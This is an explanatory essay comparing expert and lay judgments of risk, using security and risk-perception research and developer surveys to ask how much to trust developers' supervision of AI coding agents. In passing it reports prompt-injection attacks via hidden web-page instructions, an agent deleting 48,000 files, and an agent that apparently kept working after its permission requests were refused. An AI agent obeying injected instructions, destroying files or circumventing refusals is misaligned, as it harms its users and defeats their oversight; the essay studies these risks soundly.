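Computer security is the closest of these fields to AI agents because the harm is often rare and hidden, an attacker may be causing it on purpose, and the precautions take time. In *no one can hack my mind*, Ion, Reeder and Consolvo (2015) surveyed 231 people with at least five years' experience in security and 294 ordinary American internet users. The title comes from an ordinary user's explanation for preferring to memorise passwords rather than store them.

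The researchers asked people for the three most important things they did to stay safe online. Among specialists, 35% mentioned installing software updates, compared with 2% of ordinary users. For antivirus software, the figures were 7% and 42%. When asked directly, 73% of specialists and 24% of ordinary users said they used a password manager for at least some accounts, while 63% of specialists and 85% of ordinary users said they ran antivirus software on their own computers.

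Researchers have repeated the survey twice. Busse, Schäfer and Smith (2019), in *Replication*, found little change. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Replication*, surveyed 75 specialists and 990 ordinary users in 2024 and found that the groups had moved closer together on some habits. On at least one account, 99% of specialists and 93% of ordinary users used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The share of ordinary users who named antivirus software among their top three precautions had fallen to 17%. The groups still differed on password managers, as 44% of ordinary users had none, compared with 9% of specialists.

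Specialists may have been right early about two-factor authentication, with the public catching up later. This is less clear for antivirus software, because operating systems now come with more protection built in, so the specialists' old habit suits today's computers better than it suited those of 2014. Ion and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 50 people were given monitored laptops, and 38% of them encountered malware that antivirus software cleaned up. Specialists can do without a tool that still helps other people, especially if the specialists run Linux and the other people don't.

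All three surveys relied on self-reports and compared people's habits rather than how often their accounts or computers were broken into. The specialists weren't a random sample. Ion and colleagues recruited about 80% of theirs through a Google security blog, while Ortloff and colleagues recruited largely through personal contacts, most of them in Europe, and accepted people with only one year's experience.

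The most useful result for judging AI agents concerns email attachments. In the 2024 survey, 80% of specialists said it was good advice not to open attachments from unknown senders, but only 11% said they followed it, compared with 56% of ordinary users. Ten years earlier, Ion and colleagues had also found that specialists advised against opening emails or clicking on links from strangers but did both more often than ordinary users.

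The specialists' advice suggests that attachments from strangers are more dangerous than their own behaviour would imply. Some of them probably have to open such files for work, and many can recognise a suspicious one or open it on a machine where it can do little damage. Their habit is evidence about the risk to people with their skills and equipment, which differs from the risk to an ordinary user who lacks those skills.

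### Whether it makes sense to ignore security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in "So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities" (2009) that users who ignore security advice are often making a sensible economic decision. Specialists usually say instead that these users are lazy or don't understand the danger. In Herley's view, following the advice takes every user effort every day, to prevent an attack that will probably never happen to them.

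One of Herley's examples is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into entering their passwords. The standard advice is to read web addresses carefully. Ion and colleagues cite his estimate that an hour of time from every internet user in the United States is worth $2.5 billion. At that rate, a minute a day per user costs about $15 billion a year. Herley calculated that this was roughly 100 times the total cost of phishing, so reading addresses would cost far more than it saved even if it stopped every attack.

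He also found that virtually all the warnings browsers show when they can't verify a website's security certificate were false alarms. Users who click through have correctly learned that these warnings almost never indicate a real problem, and a developer who approves an agent's forty-first command without reading it has learned much the same lesson.

The usual reply is that other people bear some of the losses a careless user causes. Criminals can use her infected computer to send spam or attack others, and a reused password may let them into her employer's network. She may leave these losses out when she decides what is worth her time.

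The reply is weaker against the phishing example than it first seems, because Herley compared the cost of users' time with all phishing losses, including those that fell on banks. It has more force in the case of malware advice, where many of the victims are strangers. A separate problem with Herley's figures is that they reflect losses when some people do check addresses. If nobody did, phishing would be more profitable and more common.

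Specialists' habits fit Herley's argument quite well. A password manager or automatic updating needs little attention once it is set up, whereas scrutinising every email takes continual effort. Ortloff and colleagues found that specialists tended to favour steps that add protection, such as installing updates, while ordinary users rated advice about what not to do most highly. Many of the specialists they interviewed thought that security should be built into products and not depend on users at all. An outsider may therefore learn more from specialists' choices about which safeguards are worth the effort than about how dangerous the internet is. For AI agents, a specialist's preference for a sandbox over permission prompts would then be more informative than her use of an agent.

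### When an expert's choice is a good guide

The pharmacists' choice is informative largely because it depends on one fact that they know and many customers don't. They also pay for the pills themselves, and they choose between two products that are alike in almost every other respect. The other cases lack at least one of these advantages, and experts' choices about AI agents have some of them but not others.

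| Choice | What the expert knows | Who bears the loss | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist buys headache pills | The active ingredients are the same | The buyer | Long use by millions of people, and recalls |
| Estate agent sells her own home | Local prices and demand | The seller | Later sales of similar homes |
| Doctor chooses her own treatment | The odds, but not how another patient would feel about them | The patient | Often never, since nobody sees how the other treatment would have gone |
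| Security specialist opens a stranger's attachment | How to recognise or contain an attack | The specialist, her employer and her contacts | Late or never, if the attack is well hidden |
| Developer lets an agent edit code without asking | How the agent performs on her project | Mostly the developer and her team | Tests and review, often within hours |
| Developer gives an agent passwords and open network access | Little about how often agents leak them | Often customers or colleagues | Perhaps only when a stranger uses a password |

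A developer deciding whether to let an AI agent edit code is in a similar position to the estate agent. She has seen many similar cases, finds out fairly quickly when she is wrong, and bears much of the resulting harm. If experienced developers stop checking a certain kind of edit, other developers with similar projects have some reason to think that the AI agent does it well.

Her choice to give the agent passwords is more like opening the attachment. She may be relying on precautions others can't see, or she may never have had a problem. Being good at programming doesn't necessarily help with this choice, just as working in a hospital didn't help people choose salt.

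Experts can learn about rare harm without experiencing it themselves. A pharmacist trusts store-brand aspirin because it is regulated and other people have taken aspirin for more than a century. Developers have no comparable record for an agent whose underlying model may be a few months old. To learn how often it leaks passwords, a specialist has to rely on test results and incident reports, many of which come from the vendor.

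The pharmacist study also suggests a way to test whether experts' choices about agents reflect knowledge. Researchers could compare security specialists with other developers who use the same agent on similar projects, recording what the agent can access and whether it asks permission. They could then check whether the two groups' choices differ less among developers who understand prompt injection equally well. If so, and if the specialists had kept a safeguard that most developers drop, those who dropped it would have good reason to reconsider.

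## How expert and lay judgments of risk differ

How experts treat a hazard depends partly on how dangerous they think it is. Psychologists began comparing experts' judgments of risk with laypeople's in the 1970s, when many engineers and much of the public disagreed about nuclear power. The engineers tended to blame the public's ignorance and emotion. If they were right, outsiders should usually trust experts' estimates over laypeople's, and a developer's lack of worry about AI agents would be good evidence that the agents aren't very dangerous.

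### How people rated thirty hazards

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Three of the groups came from Eugene, Oregon: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, and 25 members of the Active Club, a community-service club for business and professional people. The fourth was 15 people from around the country who worked in risk assessment, including a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. Each person ranked the hazards, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the lowest.

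These are some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is the riskiest:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers found estimates of yearly deaths in the United States for 25 of the hazards. According to *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009), the experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with those estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. The experts apparently took "risk" to mean the number of people something kills in a year.

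Lay people's risk ratings seem to have reflected more than the number of deaths they expected in a normal year. All four groups also rated the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the risk voluntarily, how well they know it and how much they dread it. The groups largely agreed on these, and all described nuclear power as unfamiliar, uncontrollable, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Among the students and League members, four answers together predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly: how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

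The possibility of a disastrous year mattered a great deal in judgments of nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in a given year. A review committee later concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates by an unknown amount, so the gap between the public's figures and the study's is not a simple measure of the public's error.

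A developer and her neighbour could expect AI agents to cause the same number of accidents and still disagree about how risky the agents are, because the neighbour may also be thinking about how bad the worst accident could be and whether she would have any say in it.

The nine characteristics overlapped so much that the researchers could reduce them to two dimensions, usually called dread and unfamiliarity. These seemed to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk because the early analyses used group averages, which hide disagreements within a group. Sjöberg (2002) points out in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* that the two dimensions explain about 20% of the variation at the level of individuals. He adds that unfamiliarity has little effect, and that dread is probably a result of thinking something is risky rather than a cause.

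### Mistakes that both groups make

Lay people also misjudge the number of deaths when asked about it directly. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which students and League members estimated how often 41 causes of death occurred. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many.

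People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had similarly lopsided coverage of deaths, with more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The coverage may have shaped readers' beliefs, or the coverage and the beliefs may both have reflected the same interests. Someone who learns about AI agents from the news could make a similar mistake, since an agent that deletes a season of television makes a better story than one that copies a password to the wrong server.

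Experts can be overconfident too, especially when they have to go beyond their data. In one experiment, students saw a chart of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Some charts left out half of the main categories of causes. Students who saw one of these charts should have raised the share for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as bad at noticing what was missing.

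In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as good as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

### Whether experts are more accurate

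The 1979 comparison helped establish the belief that experts judge risk accurately and the public doesn't. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts' judgments were more accurate, or even that expertise made their judgments different.

Only one of the nine studies, the one with 15 experts, tested whether experts judged risk more accurately than lay people. The others covered subjects such as nuclear waste, chemicals and the millennium bug. Most found that experts worried less, but that doesn't show whose judgments were more accurate.

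The 15 experts could hardly all have had specialist knowledge of nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans. They were also unusual in rating 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than the lay groups did, since experts in most of the later studies rated risks as lower than lay people did. Comparing lay people's answers with death statistics may also have been unfair, because nobody had told them that their answers would be judged that way. A League member who ranked nuclear power first because of the harm it might do in the future was not necessarily wrong about how many deaths it had already caused.

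Experts and the public can also judge risk differently because of their social and demographic backgrounds. Men and people with more education tend to worry somewhat less about chemicals, for example, so a group of experts with more male graduates than the public sample would seem less worried even if its members had no special knowledge. Rowe and Wright found that such differences confounded the more recent studies. Comparisons of developers with the public on AI agents will have the same problem.

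Rowe and Wright's review found that hardly anyone had checked whether experts judge risk better than other people, so it doesn't show that experts are no better. They then tested this themselves with Fergus Bolger. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) compared students with life insurance underwriters, who assess how likely applicants are to die. Both groups estimated how likely various events were to kill someone, and how likely a person was to die if the event happened to them.

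The students and underwriters both ranked the events in roughly the right order but overestimated the chances. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at judging how many times deadlier one event was than another, though both groups underestimated these differences. Overall, the underwriters' advantage was small for people who assess risks for a living.

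A possible reason is that underwriters rarely find out whether they were right. An applicant may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, by which time the underwriter has forgotten the case. Wright and colleagues note that insurers assess trainees by how closely their judgments match those of senior underwriters. A trainee can therefore become a recognised expert by repeating her seniors' mistakes. A developer learns in much the same way when she copies an experienced colleague's permission settings and passes them on to the next new employee.

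### Responsibility, employers and control

Experts seem to disagree with the public about the risks they manage. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that they rate these risks as drastically smaller but judge other risks much as the public does. In his earlier work with Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg, nuclear specialists rated the risk of nuclear power much lower than the public did but agreed with the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. Food specialists showed a similar pattern.

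There are at least three explanations. Specialists may know their own field best and correctly see its risks as small. They may find it uncomfortable to think that their work endangers people. Or people who fear nuclear power may avoid jobs in it. The radon result counts somewhat against the first explanation, since nuclear specialists know a lot about radiation from any source. But they also know about the safety systems that reactors have and basements don't.

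The toxicologists are a more direct test, because they shared a profession but had different employers. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The public was much less sensitive to dose, which the toxicologists clearly understood better. Many residents treated a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and 40% said they did everything they could to avoid contact with chemicals. About 30% did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about.

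The toxicologists disagreed sharply with one another about whether animal tests could predict harm to people. In a short version of the study, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic report that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did. Industry toxicologists also had somewhat more confidence in animal tests in general, but when a test found that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to humans.

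Knowledge alone doesn't easily explain that reversal. There may be good scientific reasons to doubt a particular kind of cancer test, but university toxicologists could read the same literature. People who already viewed chemicals favourably may have been more likely to go into industry, so the survey can't show that working there changed anyone's mind. A similar survey in Britain, reported in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, also found more favourable attitudes among industry toxicologists than among academics. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* links toxicologists' technical judgments to their affiliation, gender and worldview.

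Neil and colleagues call the effect of affiliation a natural result of ambiguous science. If so, the effect should be smaller where the facts are easy to check. For example, loyalty to an AI vendor should affect an employee's estimate of how often its agent leaks passwords much more than her judgment of whether it can fix a simple bug, which customers can quickly check.

People without a professional interest can also underestimate a risk they think they control. In 1999, Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about computers and the internet, and 65.7% responded. Respondents thought the risk from computers was clearly greater for other people than for themselves, as people do with smoking. For most technologies, people rate the two risks about equally. The difference tends to be largest where people feel most in control.

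Most drivers think they are better than average, and experience seems to strengthen this belief because, as Slovic and colleagues observe, even bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident. A developer who says that AI agents are dangerous but hers is fine may be right, because she runs it in a sandbox, or she may be like these drivers. If a survey question covers only "the risk of AI agents", her answer may not show that she considers her own agent safer than others.

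People also judge each car trip separately. Only about one trip in 100,000 caused a disabling injury, so a seat belt seemed hardly worth the trouble. Over 50 years and about 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one such injury was 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip. In the earlier example, the developer's chance of harm was 1 in 2,000 per session but 31% over a year. She may be more willing to read permission prompts if she considers the yearly figure.

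### AI experts and the public

The best-known comparison of AI experts with the public is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. It defined experts as people in the United States who worked on AI and had presented at or written papers for one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024.

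The experts were much more optimistic about AI, with 56% expecting it to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. But similar shares of experts (56%) and the public (58%) worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

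The experts differed among themselves much as the toxicologists did. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The average expert view in a poll therefore depends a lot on which experts it includes.

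Pew asked about AI in general and about chatbots, not about agents, which few people used in 2024. It also defined experts mostly by their research, and someone who presents papers on medical imaging may know less about how agents behave than a web developer who uses one all day. No one can yet check answers to a question about the next 20 years, so the survey shows how far apart the two groups are but not which is closer to the truth.

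### When experience makes intuition reliable

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often very good. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that intuition becomes reliable when the environment offers cues that are stably related to what happens next and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse can sense that a premature baby has an infection before blood tests show it, because the signs are real and she has seen many sick babies. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but they lack reliable cues, because any public information that predicted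 a share's price would already be part of the price.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets these conditions. Many professionals meet them for only part of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. The conditions concern judgments made without analysis, so they matter less for a specialist who works out a risk from test results.

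A developer's intuition about an agent's visibly bad work meets both conditions fairly well. She gives the agent several tasks a day and often learns within hours whether the code does what she wanted. After a few months, she may sense that a request is too vague, or that part of the program is too tangled for the agent to change safely. A new model will make some of this knowledge outdated, but she will soon notice. She learns much less from errors that pass every test and surface a year later. She is therefore a better judge of whether the agent's code will run than of whether it will be easy to maintain.

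Destructive actions give clear feedback, but most developers see too few of them to learn much. Some cues are reliable, such as a command that deletes a folder or a connection to a live database. Others are easy to miss. The agent that deleted 48,000 files, for example, was clearing what looked like ordinary folders. Fire commanders also see few unusual fires, and they learn partly by imagining fires and discussing them with colleagues. Detailed accident reports could help developers learn in a similar way if the reports describe what the developer saw beforehand as well as what the agent destroyed.

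Permission prompts make this learning harder. A developer who refuses a suspicious command never finds out whether it would have done damage. Wright and colleagues describe a similar case from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter gives poor service to customers who look like bad tippers. When they leave small tips, he concludes he was right. A developer who refuses many harmless commands could likewise come to believe she has prevented many accidents.

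Developers get almost no feedback on data leaks. The cues may be good enough, since a password in the project folder and an upload to an outside service are both easy to recognise. But if a stranger uses the password three months later, the developer would have to trace the leak through nearly 200 sessions, and she might reasonably blame a colleague or another program. Meanwhile, every session that seems to go well makes her more confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that repetitive but thin evidence tends to produce this kind of overconfidence.

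Prompt injection is worse still, because attackers can change the cues by writing a new kind of hidden instruction once developers learn to distrust the old one. The feedback can also mislead developers, since an agent that obeys a hidden instruction and then completes its task gives them one more reason to trust it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His example was an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

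Security specialists can get some of the quick, clear feedback that developers lack by attacking agents themselves. For example, a specialist can hide instructions in 1,000 web pages and count how often the agent follows them. Her judgment of those attacks then deserves more trust than a developer's. It is less reliable for attacks she hasn't thought of, and like the mechanics with the incomplete chart, she may not notice how many her tests leave out.

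## What developers say in surveys

Unlike security specialists, most developers who use agents can't test them by attacking them. Several surveys have asked these developers how they supervise agents and what they worry about. The answers are only stated preferences, but a few surveys ask the same people about both their worries and their habits, which gives some idea of whether the worries affect what they do.

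### Use and concern from 2025 to 2026

Stack Overflow (2025), an annual survey by the question-and-answer website for programmers, collected about 49,000 responses. Of those who answered a question about agents, 31% used them at work, 17% planned to, 14% used AI only to suggest or complete code, and 38% had no plans to use agents. The survey defined agents as software that can work with "minimal to no direct human intervention", so a developer who approved each of an agent's actions might have said that she didn't use one.

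Most respondents were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information (87%) and about security and privacy (81%). About 29,000 people answered these questions, but only about 10,000 respondents used agents, so roughly two-thirds of the answers came from people who had not used them at work.

In late April 2026, Stack Overflow ran a shorter survey about agents, which 1,100 people answered. Its *Agents on a leash* compares the results with those from 2025, and *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports how many respondents were concerned overall.

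| | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use agents at work | 31% | 59% |
| Use agents at work daily | 14% | 37% |
| Concerned about accuracy | 87% | 82% |
| Strongly concerned about accuracy | 57% | 47% |
| Concerned about security and privacy | 81% | 77% |
| Strongly concerned about security and privacy | 56% | 44% |
| See cost as a barrier | 53% | 38% |

Agent use nearly doubled, while the share of people with at least some concern hardly fell. Use can grow because agents have become more useful or cheaper, even if they are no safer. Strong concern did fall by 10 to 12 percentage points, which may be because some people became less afraid or because different people answered. Stack Overflow's invitation, *Human input needed* (2026), asked readers to take a survey on AI agents, and people who use agents were probably more likely to accept.

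In April, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems. If these percentages include the 41% of respondents who didn't use agents, they overstate how cautious users are. A developer who auto-approves everything but occasionally glances at the screen might not call that autopilot. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, after the survey.

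The share of developers who use no AI seems to have stayed at about 21%. A chart in *Agents on a leash* shows it rising from 14% to 21%, which would suggest that some developers had tried AI and given up, but the comparison is probably a mistake. In the 2025 survey, 14% was the share who used AI only to suggest or complete code, and a different question found that 21.5% didn't use AI tools.

Stack Overflow's annual developer survey had 30,903 responses in the summer of 2026. Its write-up, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 66% of AI users used coding agents. Developers mostly used AI to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

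We would expect that gap if developers were keeping AI away from work where mistakes do the most damage. In 2025, 76% said they didn't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. But many developers never work on production systems, so some of the other 80% had no such work to give to an AI. The figure would be better evidence of caution if it covered only people who run live systems.

### The reported jump in trust

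Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the two surveys used different questions.

In 2025, people rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. About 3% trusted it highly, 30% trusted it somewhat and 46% distrusted it. The first two add up to 33%, and the 31% in the announcement may be a slip, since that was the share of people using agents. In 2026, people could choose from these answers instead:

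| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer beginning "I trust it". Suppose a developer thinks AI often gets code wrong, so she checks every line. In 2025 she would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust". In 2026 the closest answer was that she trusted AI when she could easily verify the output. Choosing it would have put her among the 87% even if her opinion hadn't changed.

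In 2026, 23% of people trusted AI for many tasks, compared with 33% who trusted it the year before. This doesn't show that trust fell, because "many tasks" is a stricter test than "somewhat trust".

The two questions probably reached different people as well. More than a fifth of respondents in 2025 didn't use AI, and nearly everyone who answered the question about AI use also answered the one about trust. In 2026, only 74 of 14,304 people chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". Some non-users may have said they didn't trust AI for most tasks, but probably few answered at all.

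Answers to a question about general attitudes changed much less between the surveys. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools rose from 60% to 62%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20.4% to 21.5%. If trust had nearly tripled, attitudes should have changed more.

The most popular answer in 2026 covers only work that people can easily check. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but she can't easily check whether an agent has copied a password somewhere. So nearly half of the respondents said they don't trust AI at all when it comes to leaks.

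### Careful reviewers who approve actions without looking closely

Developers can check an agent's code after it finishes, but they have to judge a command before it runs. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who has hidden instructions in a web page needs a way to send data out, and internet access can provide it.

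Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. A difference that small could easily be chance. Careful code review is therefore a weak predictor of how a developer handles permission prompts.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. A diff may give them something concrete to check. Developers who consulted documentation, however, approved the reading of secrets without close review more often than others. Only six of 76 combinations of review habit and action type showed a statistically reliable link, so neither result deserves much weight until someone replicates it.

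Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. More developers gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in planning (34%). But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The rest includes measurement error and variation in how closely each developer supervises agents from task to task.

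The activity matters less than one might expect if developers set autonomy mainly by how dangerous the work was. This may be because many agents apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project, which makes it awkward to supervise each kind of work differently. It may also be because the categories are broad, since "testing" covers both a hobby project and a bank's payment system. Even so, the result suggests that who is using an agent is a better guide to how much autonomy it has than what it is used for.

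Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more autonomy also confine them more tightly, though that would be a reasonable trade-off. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Autonomy had no reliable link with the use of a safeguard, such as restricting what the agent could access, in any of 110 combinations. The survey had 203 respondents, so it could have missed a weak link. Still, an outsider who sees a developer give an agent a lot of autonomy can't assume that the developer has also sandboxed it.

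### Why people who know about incidents might approve more

Of the 147 developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice such as agents writing passwords into code, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Oddly, the share was lower, at 43%, among the 46 who knew of no such incident or practice.

Among the aware developers, 103 often approved without close review and 44 did not, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1. Among the others, 20 did and 26 did not, or about 0.8 to 1, so the aware developers' odds were three times as high. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds ratio was 2.76. In a group that starts at 43%, that ratio would raise the share to about 68%. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.32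 to 5.78, which corresponds to a share of 50% to 82%.

It would be easy to conclude that knowing about danger makes people careless, but there are several other explanations.

Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Adjusting for experience lowered the odds ratio only from 3.02 to 2.76, which is evidence against this explanation. But two people who use agents daily may get very different numbers of permission prompts, and a developer who gets 200 a day has more chances to see something go wrong and more reason to stop reading the prompts.

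Causation could also run in the other direction. A developer who approves her agent's actions without checking them may learn about bad practices by later finding a password in code the agent wrote. Respondents answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show whether she learned about bad practices before or after she stopped checking.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, which would make them look both more aware and less careful. The result held after Wu and colleagues removed 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types of action. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule out milder forms of the habit.

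Informed developers may instead know which requests are harmless, or protect themselves in other ways. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and usage records also suggest that experienced users interrupt agents more. But developers mostly stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Developers who were more worried about agents were no more likely to use safeguards in any of 80 combinations, though some removed sensitive details from their prompts more often.

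The survey can't show which explanation is right. But most of the developers who often approved without close review had heard of something going wrong, which counts against the idea that developers skip checks only because they haven't. Some of them may think the prompts are useless.

The pattern was similar among the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Their employers may have other checks that catch mistakes later, but a patient who relied on their software would probably want them to review actions more closely than other developers do.

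### What people say they would never allow

Salerno and colleagues based their survey on what they had heard in the interviews, and 107 of its 115 respondents answered the questions about permissions. Many said there were things they would never let an agent do:

| Permission | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
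| Administrator ("root" or "sudo") access to the computer | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

These answers track the size of the possible loss fairly well. Deletion is easier to accept if there is a backup, but nobody can take back a leaked password. Some interviewees made this point, including one who relied on backups and version history to undo an agent's mistakes.

However, a developer may break her own rule without knowing it, because an unconfined agent may read her files without making a request that she notices. The 62% who said they would never grant access to sensitive data were describing how they would answer a request. They would need a log to find out whether their agents had read such data anyway, and only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues kept or audited logs of agents' actions.

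Refusing a request may not stop an agent from acting on it either. One interviewee was debugging with OpenAI's Codex and turned down several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found a permitted route or had got around the refusals.

Most respondents (82.2%) were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when its access had clear limits. Fewer (57.0%) were more willing when they trusted the tool or vendor. Many respondents therefore considered how much they could lose as well as how likely the agent was to misbehave.

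About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues think the first figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. Another had three hours to deliver some work and said they read nothing.

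### How much autonomy Microsoft developers would accept

Developers may give agents more freedom than they think wise, perhaps because their colleagues do. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers then sorted 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the highest level of autonomy that each would allow:

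1. AI plays no part.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto it.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

The median answer was level 3, and 74% of answers were at that level or below. Another 10% allowed AI to act subject to a veto, and 16% allowed full automation. Three language models sorted the answers by fixed rules, and their results closely matched those of two researchers who checked a sample.

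Most of these developers wanted to sign off on AI's work, but a sign-off can be a careful review or a quick click. The habits that Wu and colleagues recorded suggest that many developers don't fully carry out the role they say they want to keep.

Developers accepted less autonomy for design and planning than for writing code, and less still for work such as mentoring and communication. They accepted more for testing, code review and security work, where several saw AI as an extra check. The kind of work and the other factors in the main statistical model together explained only 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. The model explained 49% when it also allowed for lasting differences between individuals. As in the survey of 203 agent users, differences between people mattered much more than differences between activities.

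Some of those personal differences had little to do with how safe AI is. Developers who were more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy, as did those with more experience with AI tools. Developers accepted less autonomy for tasks they enjoyed and identified with. Years of experience in software engineering had no clear effect.

Experience with AI could be linked to trust because people learn what the tools do well, because enthusiasts use AI more, or because a long run without visible trouble makes people less worried about rare harms they haven't encountered. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

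### What it means when developers don't use agents

In 2025, 38% of people had no plans to use agents, though many of them probably had reasons other than distrust.

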